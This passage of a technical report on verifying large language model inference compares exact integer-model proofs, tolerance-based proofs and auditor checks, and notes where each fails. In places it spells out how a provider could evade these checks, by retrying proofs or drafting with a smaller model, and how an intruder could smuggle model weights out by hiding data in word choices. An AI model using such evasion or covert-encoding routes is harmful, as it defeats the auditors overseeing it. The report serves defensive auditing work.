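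Perplexity is a poor guide to the benchmark losses. Qwen3-30B-A3B has by far the smallest rise in perplexity but the largest fall on MMLU. Solberg traces much of this to the gap between the logits of each model's best and second-best answers. The median gap is 8.3 for Qwen2.5-32B, but only 5.6 for Qwen3-32B and 5.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The integer model's error in that gap is about 2 for all three, so it changes more answers in the two Qwen3 models, which have more near-ties.

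Benchmark scores also don't show changes that cancel out. On GSM8K, BF16 Qwen3-32B solved 54 problems that the integer model failed, and the integer model solved 31 that BF16 failed. As a result, 85 of the 1,319 results changed, but the score fell by 1.7 points. Chance would be unlikely to produce that loss, but it could easily produce Qwen2.5-32B's loss of 0.6 points, or about eight problems.

### The change of answer style in Qwen3-32B

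Most of Qwen3-32B's accuracy loss on GSM8K came from a change in how the model writes its answers. Its developers trained it both to answer directly and to reason at length first. Given worked examples but no chat template, it sometimes opens with a phrase like "Okay, let's see" and goes through the problem step by step. The BF16 model did this in 92 of 1,319 answers (7%) and the integer model in 527 (40%).

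| Version of Qwen3-32B | Step-by-step answers |
| --- | --- |
| FP8 | 43 |
| BF16 | 92 |
| INT8 | 324 |
| Integer model | 527 |

In this test, step-by-step answers were right less often than direct ones (89.2% against 94.2% for the integer model). At those rates, the integer model would have scored about 93.9%, the same as BF16, if it had answered step by step only 92 times. This estimate is rough, because the problems on which it switched style may be harder than the others.

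Such small errors probably have so large an effect because they change the opening words. If the model gives nearly equal probability to starting the calculation and to starting with "Okay", a slight rounding bias can tip the choice the same way on hundreds of problems. Every later token then continues in the style of the first.

The test's limit on answer length also matters. Solberg allowed 256 tokens per answer for Qwen2.5-32B, but Qwen3-32B's step-by-step answers often ran past that before reaching a final number. Solberg therefore raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for the Qwen3 models, because at 256 the score would mostly have measured how often each version switched style. An auditor who kept the shorter limit might have concluded that the conversion had badly damaged the model's mathematical ability.

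The switch also occurs in models that were not built for proofs. INT8, a format in ordinary use, more than tripled the number of step-by-step answers while scoring slightly above BF16. Qwen3-30B-A3B never switched style in any version, so results from one model are weak evidence of whether another will switch.

### Which rounding steps cause the loss

To find the causes, Solberg raised the precision of one step at a time and measured how much of the excess log-perplexity this removed. For Qwen2.5-32B, 12-bit queries and keys removed 37% of the excess and raised greedy agreement from 86.3% to 88.6%. A floating-point softmax, a finer SiLU table and a 16-bit result for one of the MLP's products each removed 3% or less. Recalibrating on encyclopaedia text also made almost no difference.

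Queries and keys are sensitive, probably because their products go through an exponential. If rounding raises one token's attention score by 0.5, its weight relative to the other tokens grows by a factor of e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65. About 63% of the excess remains unexplained, and Solberg suspects it comes from the 8-bit inputs to the matrix products and the 8-bit values in attention.

Solberg repeated the test on part of the same text and found that the causes differ between models. In Qwen3-32B, the main cause is rounding the input to the last matrix product of each MLP. Leaving that input unrounded removed 57% of the excess, while rounding the queries and keys more finely removed 21%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, rounding the queries and keys more finely removed more than all of the excess, but the excess was only 2% and the uncertainty is wide.

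Some of the loss came from poorly chosen scales rather than too few bits. Sable uses one exponential table for all attention scores, so the product of the query and key scales must equal a constant, and making one scale finer makes the other coarser. An earlier calibration made the query scale so fine that the keys in most Qwen3 layers used only about 2 of their 8 bits. Balancing the two scales cut the excess perplexity of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 4.1% to 1.9%, and that of Qwen3-32B from 8.6% to 6.6%, without lengthening the proof. Solberg did not apply this change to Qwen2.5-32B.

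More bits would help further but make proofs slower. The troublesome MLP input in Qwen3-32B is a partial exception, since a ninth bit there would remove 46% of the excess and already fits Sable's proof system. Solberg left the ninth bit out because the GSM8K score fell in a trial, possibly through another change of style. Lower perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee that the integer model will answer more like the original.

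### Why an honest reply fails an exact check

FlashProve's integer model seems to stay closer to its original than Sable's does. According to Solberg, its top choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of WikiText-2 text and 9.4% in another. But FlashProve and Sable converted different models, so this doesn't show that FlashProve's conversion method is better. FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmark to measure how these differences affect answers.

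Even a low rate of disagreement adds up over a whole reply. If the two versions agree at 93.2% of positions and each position is independent of the others, the chance that they agree on all 100 tokens of a reply is

0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or about 1 in 1,100. At a disagreement rate of 9.4% it is about 1 in 19,000. For Sable's Qwen2.5-32B, with 86.3% agreement, it is about 1 in 2.5 million.

Ticong reports a direct test of this gap with FlashProve. Researchers compared each token in 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's top choice. No reply matched at every position. The researchers did not run the full proofs, but a sound proof system could not have certified any of these replies as an exact match.

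The calculation for 100-token replies predicts about 0.2 complete matches among 192, so finding none is unsurprising. However, it assumes that disagreements are independent, but they cluster where several next tokens have similar probabilities. A reply that copies out a standard licence will have few disagreements, while a poem may have many. Suppose half the replies have a disagreement rate of 1% and the other half 12.6%. The average is still 6.8%, but about 18% of 100-token replies, or 35 of 192, would match completely, because half of them have a 0.99¹⁰⁰ (about 37%) chance of doing so. Since none matched, the disagreements cannot have clustered that strongly if the stored replies were anywhere near 100 tokens long.

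The 6.8% also comes from human-written text. A greedy reply consists of tokens the floating-point model ranked first, often by a wide margin, so the integer model may disagree less often on such replies. Sampling has the opposite effect, because a sampled reply will contain tokens that neither version ranked first. None of the 192 replies matched, but the true share of matching replies could still be as high as about 1.6%.

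An auditor who required an exact proof would therefore reject nearly every reply from an honest floating-point service. Ticong notes that the mismatches show a compatibility problem between two ways of running a model and do not establish that a provider substituted a different model. Infobae reports that Anthropic lists this problem among FlashProve's limits.

### Right weights, wrong arithmetic

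Some differences from the expected output are real faults in the service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic attributes all of them to its infrastructure, so the weights were presumably correct.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, that rose to 16% in the worst hour. The other two bugs had separate causes. One caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters, and the other caused the missing likely tokens. A misconfigured optimisation on TPU servers produced the characters by sometimes giving a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. It also led to obvious syntax errors in code.

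In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The software computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler had moved some operations to 32 bits for speed, so different steps produced different results for which token was most likely. For example, if one step records the highest probability as 0.4010 and another holds the same token's probability in BF16 as 0.4004, a test that keeps only tokens with at least the recorded maximum will drop the most likely token.

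Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the sampling code. Removing it exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision.

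Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* claims that tests generated from a specification of the token-selection step would have found the approximation bug, though this is easier to show after the bug has been located. Such bugs can also appear in more places now. Anthropic named three kinds of chip in 2025 and gave the number as four in a later video that Willison transcribed. Each kind has its own inference software.

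A weight commitment would have revealed none of these faults. An exact proof could have caught a dropped top token, because the replacement token has a lower logit, but only if the honest service already matched the integer model. Suppose an honest floating-point service disagrees with the integer model at 6.8% of positions, and a fault changes another 1% of tokens. In a 200-token reply, the auditor would expect about 14 mismatches without the fault and about 16 with it, a difference too small to notice. Even if mismatches were independent, the auditor would need several thousand tokens to tell the two rates apart.

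### What tests of the BF16 model say about the integer model

Suppose the auditor has spent the month testing the BF16 release, and the provider then offers proofs about the integer model. Scores on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning will probably carry over to the integer model with a small loss. Across Solberg's three models, MMLU scores fell by 1.4 to 1.6 points and GSM8K scores by 0.6 to 1.7. These results cover only two benchmarks and one family of models, but the losses are consistent.

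The auditor's transcripts carry over to the integer model much less well. Most long replies will differ somewhere, and the integer model may never produce a specific answer that the auditor saw from the BF16 model. This matters if the audit relies on particular examples, such as a set of dangerous requests that the model refused.

How often a behaviour occurs is also uncertain. The share of step-by-step answers in Qwen3-32B rose almost sixfold while the MMLU score fell by only 1.4 points. A refusal often depends on the first few words too, so a model that is about equally likely to refuse or help could shift in the same way. Solberg's tests do not cover harmful requests, and the Qwen3 tests left out the chat template that customers' requests normally go through.

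Findings about rare behaviour are the hardest to carry over between the two models. If the BF16 model gave dangerous help in 5 of 1,000 test replies, and the integer model's rate were 1.5 percentage points higher, about the size of the MMLU loss, the integer model would give dangerous help in 20. The benchmark scores neither rule this out nor give reason to expect it.

With open weights, the auditor can run the same prompts through both versions and count the changes in each direction, as Solberg did for GSM8K. If 40 refusals became answers and 38 answers became refusals, the refusal rate would barely move, but the auditor would have 40 new answers to read. Two runs of the BF16 model on a busy server would also differ on some prompts, so the auditor should repeat the BF16 test to see how many changes to expect without the conversion.

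## Three ways to deal with the gap

A provider that wants provable replies can serve the integer model itself, use a proof that tolerates rounding errors, or make its floating-point engine give the same result every time.

### Serving the integer model

If customers' replies come from the integer model, an honest reply passes an exact proof. Sable includes an engine for serving the integer model, and Solberg compares it with an engine that serves Qwen2.5-32B in FP8. With 32 customers at a time, Sable's engine generates tokens at 79% of the FP8 rate and takes 2.7 times as long to process a prompt. With one customer, the two engines generate tokens at about the same rate, probably because most of the time then goes to reading the weights from memory, and both store 8 bits per weight.

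The slower prompt processing matters most for services with long prompts. In the earlier example of a 4,096-token text with a 512-token reply, where 32 customers share the processor, Sable's engine uses about 2.3 seconds of processor time per text, roughly half of it on the prompt. At the FP8 engine's rates, the same work would take about 1.3 seconds. A provider with this traffic would need about 1.7 times as many processors to run Sable's engine, not counting any needed to prove replies.

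Customers would also get a model that differs slightly from the release, because the conversion reduces accuracy and changes the style of replies. In return, the auditor can test the exact function that produces those replies and can reproduce any of them token for token.

The provider has to serve the integer model to every customer whose reply might need a proof. If it used the integer model only for requests marked as audits, the proofs would not be evidence about other customers' replies. An auditor can prevent this by asking for the proof only after the reply has arrived.

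### Proving a random part of the integer run

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the proving work by having the provider prove only parts of each run. Its system, SLP, uses a fixed-point model, which stores fractions as integers with an agreed scale. SLP cuts the model into chunks, about two per layer, or 163 for Llama 2 70B. After the provider commits to the numbers that pass between all the chunks, a random draw decides which chunks it must prove. It must always prove the two chunks that handle the prompt and the answer.

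For Llama 2 70B, Lim and Yong proved those two chunks and three random ones in 1,259 seconds, on a server with 2 TB of memory and no graphics processor. The proof is 4.34 MiB and takes 46.3 seconds to check. If exactly one of the other 161 chunks is wrong, the random draw includes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. An auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of finding it. Substituting a cheaper model would probably make many chunks wrong. If half of them were wrong, three draws would find at least one 87.5% of the time.

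These probabilities assume that the provider can't retry until it gets a convenient draw. If the draw depends only on the provider's own commitment, the provider can make a new attempt in 12.5 milliseconds for the small model GPT-2. Lim and Yong therefore require somebody outside the provider to record one commitment per request and then supply fresh randomness.

SLP makes proofs smaller but does not close the gap. Its fixed-point model agrees with the floating-point reference on the top token at 84.8% to 84.9% of 334,705 positions, slightly less often than Sable's conversion of Qwen2.5-32B. An early version produced nonsense because it kept only 12 bits for the values that pass between layers, and Lim and Yong solved this by keeping about 24. They also warn that a proof of a fixed-point rerun is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place. A provider that uses SLP therefore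 still has to serve the fixed-point model.

### Accepting tokens near the top

FlashProve has an optional policy that accepts any token within configured limits, so a provider can keep its floating-point engine. Honest replies should usually pass if the limits are wide enough.

The same allowance lets many other replies pass. Suppose that, whatever the earlier tokens were, the limits allow two tokens at 20 positions of a 100-token reply and only one at the other 80. Then 2²⁰ replies, about a million, would pass. The floating-point engine would have produced one of them under greedy decoding, but the others would also pass the proof check, whatever produced them.

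The difference matters when a provider uses a small model to draft text and the advertised model to check it, a common way to speed up generation. If the check accepts only the advertised model's exact choices, the small model doesn't change the wording the customer gets. But if it accepts any token within loose limits, the customer gets the small model's wording wherever it passes. Tighter limits would let less of that wording through but reject more honest replies.

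### Checking each operation against its own error bound

FlashProve-Next, Song's unreviewed proposal of November 2026, applies the tolerance to calculations inside the model. The engine runs in its normal floating-point format while added software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. After the reply, the provider commits to these records. A random draw then picks blocks, which are small pieces of the computation such as one matrix product for one token. For each chosen block, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded input and shows that the recorded output lies within an error bound.

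For a sum of products, the bound has roughly the form

|computed − exact| ≤ γ · Σ|aᵢbᵢ| + a small allowance for storing the result,

where γ depends on the number format and the order of the additions. Suppose γ is 0.001. If the products are 500 and −499, the exact sum is 1 and the bound is 0.999. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is again 1, but the bound is only 0.001. A fixed tolerance of 1% could reject an honest result in the first case, while a tolerance wide enough for that case would accept almost any small answer in the second. Song therefore calculates the bound for each block from its actual inputs. In tests on two small models, the median bound was between 0.4% and 2.9% of the value it applied to, depending on the operation.

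Each check starts from a recorded input, so errors from earlier blocks do not build up in the bound. Checking only the result of each layer would require about one-seventh as many recorded values as checking every matrix product, but the worst-case errors multiply as they pass through the layer. For Qwen3-0.6B, the median bound on a layer's result was about 10⁸⁷ times the size of the change the layer made, so the check would have accepted anything.

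Keeping these records reduced the engine's throughput by 1% to 13% in tests with Qwen3-4B, with the largest losses for long prompts and several customers at once.

### What 105 samples can establish

FlashProve-Next draws its samples from three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation that generates the reply, and the choices of tokens. The pools are separate because samples from a single pool could miss shortcuts in generating the reply when the prompt is long. With 10,000 prompt tokens and 500 generated ones, generation accounts for only about 5% of the computation.

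Within the two computation pools, a block's chance of selection is proportional to the computation it requires. If at least half of a pool, measured this way, is wrong, each draw misses the wrong part with probability at most 1/2. All 105 draws miss it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider can retry in private, and Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. The chance that any of them succeeds is then at most

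2⁶⁴ · 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

or about 1 in 2 trillion. Other parts of the proof can also fail, and Song sets the limit for all of them together at 2⁻⁴⁰.

A smaller threshold requires more samples, and proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. The table uses the same limits on attempts and on total error.

| Share of a pool that must be wrong | Samples per pool | Samples in total | Proving work |
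| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

At the default threshold, the guarantee allows a provider to skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply. Song accepts this because the usual ways of saving money change much more of the computation. In tests with Qwen3-0.6B, switching to another model or compressing the weights to 4 bits made all the computation count as wrong. That result depends on counting a block as wrong when a block feeding into it is wrong. When Song counted each block on its own, one way of skipping layers saved 38% of the computation, yet almost every block still counted as correct.

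The tolerance also lets a provider skip some computation without being detected. In long texts, most earlier tokens have very little influence on the next one, and leaving them out can change the result by less than rounding does. Song estimated that an ideal shortcut for Qwen3-4B could skip 33% to 37% of the computation on a text of 32,768 tokens without failing a check. A real provider would not know in advance which tokens it could ignore, so it would probably save less.

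For an auditor interested in behaviour, small changes to tokens are a bigger problem than a provider saving computation. One changed word can turn a warning into advice. A software fault that affects 1% of the tokens is also far below the threshold, but with 105 random draws from the generated tokens, about 65% of attempts at a proof would include a bad token and fail. An honest provider would soon notice the failures, but a provider that kept retrying would have a valid proof after about three attempts.

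An auditor can make private retries much less useful by supplying the random seed after the provider has committed to its records. Song then allows for 2³⁰ attempts and uses 51 samples per pool, which leaves a chance of 2³⁰ · 2⁻⁵¹ = 2⁻²¹, or about 1 in 2 million, that any attempt succeeds. The 450-second proof for Qwen3-0.6B used this version. Including preparation, the proof took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the reply for one customer. An earlier proof with all 315 samples took 3,878 seconds on a slower processor for a text of only 152 tokens.

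Song suggests proving 1% of replies to keep the total computation close to that of serving alone. Nobody has yet produced a full proof of this kind for a model of Sable's size. The live test with Qwen3-30B-A3B proved sampled matrix products, but it did not link their inputs to the engine's records or their outputs to the reply the customer received.

### When honest replies fail the check

Error bounds are useful only if honest engines stay within them. Song tested five models on one type of processor, and none of 1,846,272 matrix-product and expert blocks exceeded its bound. If the blocks were independent, the failure rate would be at most about 1.6 per million blocks, with 95% confidence. But a proof samples 210 blocks from the two computation pools, so up to one honest reply in about 3,000 could fail. The test alone therefore can't confirm Song's target of one failure per million replies.

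That target depends on every kernel keeping to its published rounding limits, and Song found a common configuration in which some do not. By default, the software library PyTorch uses 16-bit partial totals for some long sums. In Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of 3,024 tested results from two kinds of matrix product were outside their bounds, by a factor of up to 31. Keeping the partial totals and the final logits in 32 bits reduces throughput by only 1.2% to 2.7%, but a provider has to know to change the settings.

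A failed proof can also reveal secrets. Whether the numbers stay within their bounds depends on values inside the model, so an observer who sees which replies the provider can't prove learns something about those values. Suppose one possible set of secret weights causes a failure in one reply per 2²⁰ and another set never does. If the first set is in use, an observer who sends 2²⁰ requests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and so can tell the two sets apart fairly often. Reporting failed proofs as outages doesn't prevent this, because the outages would still depend on the secret weights.

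If the weights and prompt are public, a failure reveals little, because anyone can calculate the values inside the model. Leakage is still a concern when the fine-tuned weights are private or the system prompt is hidden. A failure might also reveal something about another customer's request, because requests that share a batch can change each other's rounding.

Song also uses this argument against integer models, since a provider that serves floating-point replies and tries to prove them with an integer model will often fail to do so. The objection is much weaker if the provider serves the integer model itself, because its proofs then fail only when a value leaves the permitted range. This never happened in Solberg's tests.

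### Making floating-point arithmetic repeatable

A provider can also keep floating-point arithmetic and fix the order of every addition. Batch-invariant kernels do this within one engine, and such kernels made all 1,000 runs match in the Thinking Machines study. An auditor with the same weights, software and type of processor can then rerun a reply and expect an exact match.

As of 2026, there is little comparable evidence on how much this slows inference. Second-hand accounts report a minimal slowdown for DeepSeek and about 5% for Thinking Machines, but omit the test conditions needed to compare them. A provider would have to measure the slowdown for its own model and traffic.

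Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same result on different hardware. The common standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies how to round a sum or a product, but allows processors to approximate functions such as the exponential. Even on one machine, two versions of a math library can return slightly different values.

Verde, a 2025 system for checking work done by several servers, uses its own library of reproducible operators to get the same result from each server. It needs exact agreement because it settles disputes by finding the first step at which two servers differ and having a referee rerun it. Without reproducible operators, rounding could make two honest servers disagree. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure whose number of rounds grows with the logarithm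 of the model's size. Repeated halving finds one step among a million in about 20 rounds.

According to Song, Verde's operators slow inference on one processor by 58% to 98% in FP32, the 32-bit floating-point format. Providers normally serve models in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which are faster than FP32, so the slowdown relative to an ordinary service would probably be larger.

Repeatable arithmetic makes a rerun conclusive, but a proof for people who can't rerun the model would still have to cover every rounding step. Rounding inside a sum breaks the polynomial structure that sumcheck relies on, so each rounding would need its own check. For 4,096 tokens, multiplying by the weights of Qwen2.5-32B alone takes about 133 trillion additions, while Sable's whole proof for that length involves about 83 billion intermediate values. Graphics processors add several products before rounding, which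 would reduce the number of checks, but probably not by the factor of 1,600 needed to match Sable. Song avoids proving each rounding by showing only that the final result lies within its bound.

### Choosing between an exact substitute and an approximate original

Solberg and Song disagree about what a proof should cover. Solberg argues that a proof needs an exactly defined function, that the provider must serve that function, and that approximate checks of floating-point inference "answer a different question". Solberg is referring to statistical fingerprints of a model's internal values, but the remark also applies to proofs with tolerances, because they accept more than one result. Song argues that an integer model invented for the proof "is not what runs", so the proof covers the wrong model and an honest provider will sometimes be unable to produce it.

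Song is right about a provider that keeps its floating-point engine, since exact proofs would reject nearly all of its replies. But a provider that follows Solberg's advice runs the integer model, so the proof covers the model it deploys. Solberg's concern about approximate checks also depends on where the tolerance is. If the engine keeps its logits in 32 bits, rounding gives a provider in Song's design very little freedom over a token that the proof checks. At a temperature of 1, the provider could raise the probability of a chosen token by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, plus half a percent of the token's original probability. The provider gets much more freedom from the tokens and blocks that the proof does not check.

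| | Serve an integer model (Sable) | Tolerate rounding (FlashProve-Next) | Make floating-point repeatable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the evidence covers | Every token of the reply, exactly | Less than half of each pool breaks the rules | Every token, if the auditor reruns the reply |
| What is given up | The original model's exact behaviour | Any guarantee about smaller changes | Free choice of kernels and hardware, and a practical proof for people who can't rerun the model |
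| Cost of serving | 79% of the FP8 generation rate, prompts 2.7 times slower | 1% to 13% of throughput for recording | From a reported minimum to 98% slower |
| Cost of evidence | About 40 to 50 times Sable's own inference | About 103 times inference for one customer, for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | One more run of the model |

For open weights, an auditor has the strongest reason to ask the provider to serve an integer model when the audit relies on the exact wording of replies. The auditor can repeat the month of tests on that model, and a valid proof then covers each word the model generated. If the provider refuses to change its engine, Song's method could in principle still detect a complete switch to a cheaper model, but it would give much weaker evidence that the provider had not altered a particular answer. If the provider uses repeatable kernels and publishes the exact software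 and settings, an auditor with suitable hardware may need neither kind of proof.

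## Checks that do not need a proof

An auditor of an open-weight model can run the prompt and the provider's reply through its own copy of the model to check whether that model would plausibly have written the reply. As with a proof, this takes one pass over the text, which is much faster than generating the reply. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that inference engines use the hardware three to five times less efficiently when generating short texts than when reading them.

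The auditor can't require a service that uses floating-point arithmetic to match a reference output exactly. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services under greedy decoding, and no reply matched the output of their local copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The auditor therefore has to decide how far an honest provider's reply may differ from the reference.

### Comparing values inside the model

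*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compares activations, the numbers that a model's layers output. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the last layer's row of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B) and saves the 128 largest in magnitude, because rounding disturbs large values least. It stores them as a polynomial that maps their positions in the row to their values. This fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full rows of all 32 tokens.

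The auditor reruns the model, finds the 128 largest values in its own row, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions to get the provider's values. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives the power of two, and a mantissa, which gives the digits. In BF16, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², and the next number up, 6.53125, has the same exponent and a mantissa one step higher. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, where the exponents agree, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8.

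| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
| --- | --- |
| The right model on various processors | at most 20 |
| The right model with various attention kernels | at most 28 |
| The right model, with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| The right model, with a hidden instruction to avoid the topic of poverty | at least 74 |
| The right model, with a hidden instruction to advertise vitamins | at least 95 |
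| A different model | at least 125 |

The check raised no false alarms and missed none of these changes. Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the errors of honest runs, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than the wide gap between 28 and 67. They expect slight fine-tuning and small changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference was also small in early trials, and an auditor might need the provider's exact hardware and attention kernel to tell the two apart.

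A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the advertised model wrote the text. The provider could generate a reply with a small model, run the advertised model over it once, and save the fingerprint from that run. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this, which is a serious weakness for an audit of behaviour.

Fingerprints work best when a provider is paid for honest work and can't predict which replies will be checked. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used them this way on computers it did not control. Its checkers worked up to 100 times faster than the machines that generated the text, and they penalised machines whose results failed. *VeriLLM* (2025) argues against this approach because a trusted party must rerun the model. An auditor can do that when the weights are open, but others must then trust the auditor or repeat the work.

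An older method, SVIP, avoids the rerun. A trusted party trains a small extra model that turns the last layer's activations into a label the user can predict from the prompt and a secret. The provider can learn the secret by signing up as a customer, so the trusted party has to keep changing it. In the comparison by Ong and colleagues, SVIP took 5.6 milliseconds to check a result, compared with 81 milliseconds for their own method. However, SVIP rejected 4.41% of honest results and accepted 3% of dishonest ones.

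### Repeating the provider's random choices

An auditor who knows the random seed can check the words themselves by repeating the sampling. The auditor computes the logits in one pass, draws a token at each position, and compares the result with the reply. Rinberg and colleagues found that the prompt and seed determine about 98% of tokens. Rounding noise can change the other 2%, so for those they estimate how likely an honest engine would have been to pick the returned token.

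They need two estimators because engines sample in two ways. Some, such as Hugging Face's, give each token a range between 0 and 1 as wide as its probability, then pick the token whose range contains a random number u, as Sable does. In the earlier three-token example, A's range ends at 0.574 and B's at 0.922. If u is 0.57, the rerun picks A, but B's range starts just 0.004 away. The estimator for these engines replaces u with a bell curve centred on it and measures how much of the curve falls in each token's range. With a standard deviation of 0.01, B gets about 34% and C practically nothing. A reply that continues with B is therefore unremarkable, but one that continues with C would be strong evidence against the provider.

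Engines such as vLLM instead add a random number to each token's logit (at a temperature of 1) and pick the token with the highest total. In the example, the logits of A, B and C are 5, 4.5 and 3. Suppose the seed gives 0.30, 0.79 and 0.10. The totals are then 5.30, 5.29 and 3.10, so the engine picks A by a margin of 0.01. If rounding typically shifts each logit by 0.01, the engine would pick B about 24% of the time and would never pick C.

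Karvonen and colleagues developed the same scores in *DiFR*, which require the provider to send only the reply. Rinberg and colleagues report that with 300 tokens, a sample from a 4-bit model looked more suspicious than one from the original model in more than 99.9% of comparisons. A variant that also compares compressed activations reached that accuracy with two tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues use the scores to detect theft. An intruder on an inference server could smuggle out the model's weights by encoding them in the choice of words, so a separate server reruns a random sample of replies and checks for word choices that are inconsistent with the seed. In tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the intruder could hide data in less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity without being detected. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

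The paper gives the false-alarm rate for this result as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. If the rate is per token, a 500-token reply would contain up to five false alarms on average at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one reply in 20 would contain any. About 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens also got the worst possible score. This problem shrank when a token was treated as dangerous only if its logit also ranked low, for example outside the top eight. An auditor should therefore judge a provider on many tokens rather than one.

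This method was designed for a company that checks its own servers using a tamper-evident log of every prompt, reply and seed. An outside auditor can keep its own log and should choose the seeds itself, as with Sable's nonce. The provider then has to accept those seeds and disclose how its engine turns them into random numbers. Near-ties still leave the provider some freedom in choosing tokens. A 500-token reply has about ten near-ties, and with two acceptable tokens at each, roughly a thousand different replies would pass.

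### Opening a few values on request

Anchuri and colleagues' protocol lets the auditor check an output without rerunning the model. It also starts from a published Merkle commitment to the weights. For each prompt, the provider returns the output and a commitment to every activation in the run. The auditor sends a random challenge only after receiving both. The challenge selects a path through the network, from one output value back to the input through one value in each layer. The provider then opens the values on the path, the values that feed into them, and the weights that connect them.

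At each step the auditor checks a small sum. Suppose a value depends on two earlier values, 2 and 3, with weights 4 and −1. It should be 4·2 − 3 = 5, so the check fails if the provider claims 6. The provider could make the sum equal 6 by changing the 2 to 2.25, but then 2.25 has to match the sum computed from the previous layer. The auditor follows the path back to the input, which the provider can't change because the auditor supplied it. Checking isolated values would work less well, because in the team's experiments the differences between two models appeared mainly in late layers.

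The provider can produce this evidence in milliseconds, and the auditor needs neither a graphics processor nor the weights. The protocol is not zero-knowledge, which matters little for open weights. In experiments on image classifiers and Llama 2 7B, the test always distinguished models that behaved very differently, and three attempts to forge activations failed.

The test is much weaker against a provider that alters only a few values. A single path has at most a 1/N chance of finding one altered value in a layer of N values. Qwen2.5-32B has layers of 27,648 values, so an auditor would need about 83,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language model inference as an open problem. Their rule also requires each sum to match exactly, so an auditor of an ordinary floating-point service would have to add a tolerance.

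*TensorCommitments* (2026) also has the provider commit to activations. It reports extra work of 0.97% of a forward pass for the provider and 0.12% for the auditor, who doesn't rerun the model.

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, hide test tokens in the prompt. The user encrypts the prompt and mixes in three tokens for which a trusted party has already computed the logits. The provider works on the encrypted text and can't tell which tokens are the test, so it has to return correct logits for all of them. The summed difference in logits was at most 10.9 between honest runs with different batch sizes, and at least 471 after a single step of fine-tuning.

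That sensitivity would be useful to an auditor, but the extra tokens do not interact with the real prompt. A provider that skipped one token of a 100-token prompt would pass 97% of the time. Computing on encrypted text is also slow. Pal and colleagues report a 15-fold speed-up over the best earlier proof system for Llama 2 7B, but that comparison predates FlashProve and Sable.

### Tests that see only the text

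If the provider won't cooperate, the auditor can examine only the model's replies. Benchmark scores are a poor way to identify the model. Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% on MMLU for Llama 3 70B and 77.8% for its 8-bit version, a gap that a slightly different temperature could explain. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either, because models rarely report their own size or precision correctly, and a system prompt can make them give another name. Token probabilities are more informative, but in March 2025 four of the 11 providers the study surveyed did not return any.

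Gao, Liang and Guestrin used model equality testing to compare Llama endpoints with Meta's weights. The test needs many replies from both the API and a local copy of the model. It measures how often two replies have the same character or token at the same position, and checks whether replies from different sources are less alike than replies from the same source. It then shuffles the two sets together and repeats the calculation to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce. Cai and colleagues found that the test usually missed 8-bit versions of smaller models. It did better with 70-billion-parameter models, but when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the substitute, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms.

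*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API reply per prompt. The auditor also generates 100 replies locally with the reference model, then scores every reply, giving higher scores to those that use tokens the reference model ranks low. The position of the API's reply is the share of local replies it outscores, so it is 0.8 if the reply outscores 80 of the 100. Over many prompts, the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the models are the same. If they bunch together, the API is running something else. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, so the provider has no obvious way to recognise the audit.

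Each figure in the table is the probability of detection, averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100% of requests. Both tests used 100 API replies per trial, and random guessing would score about 0.05.

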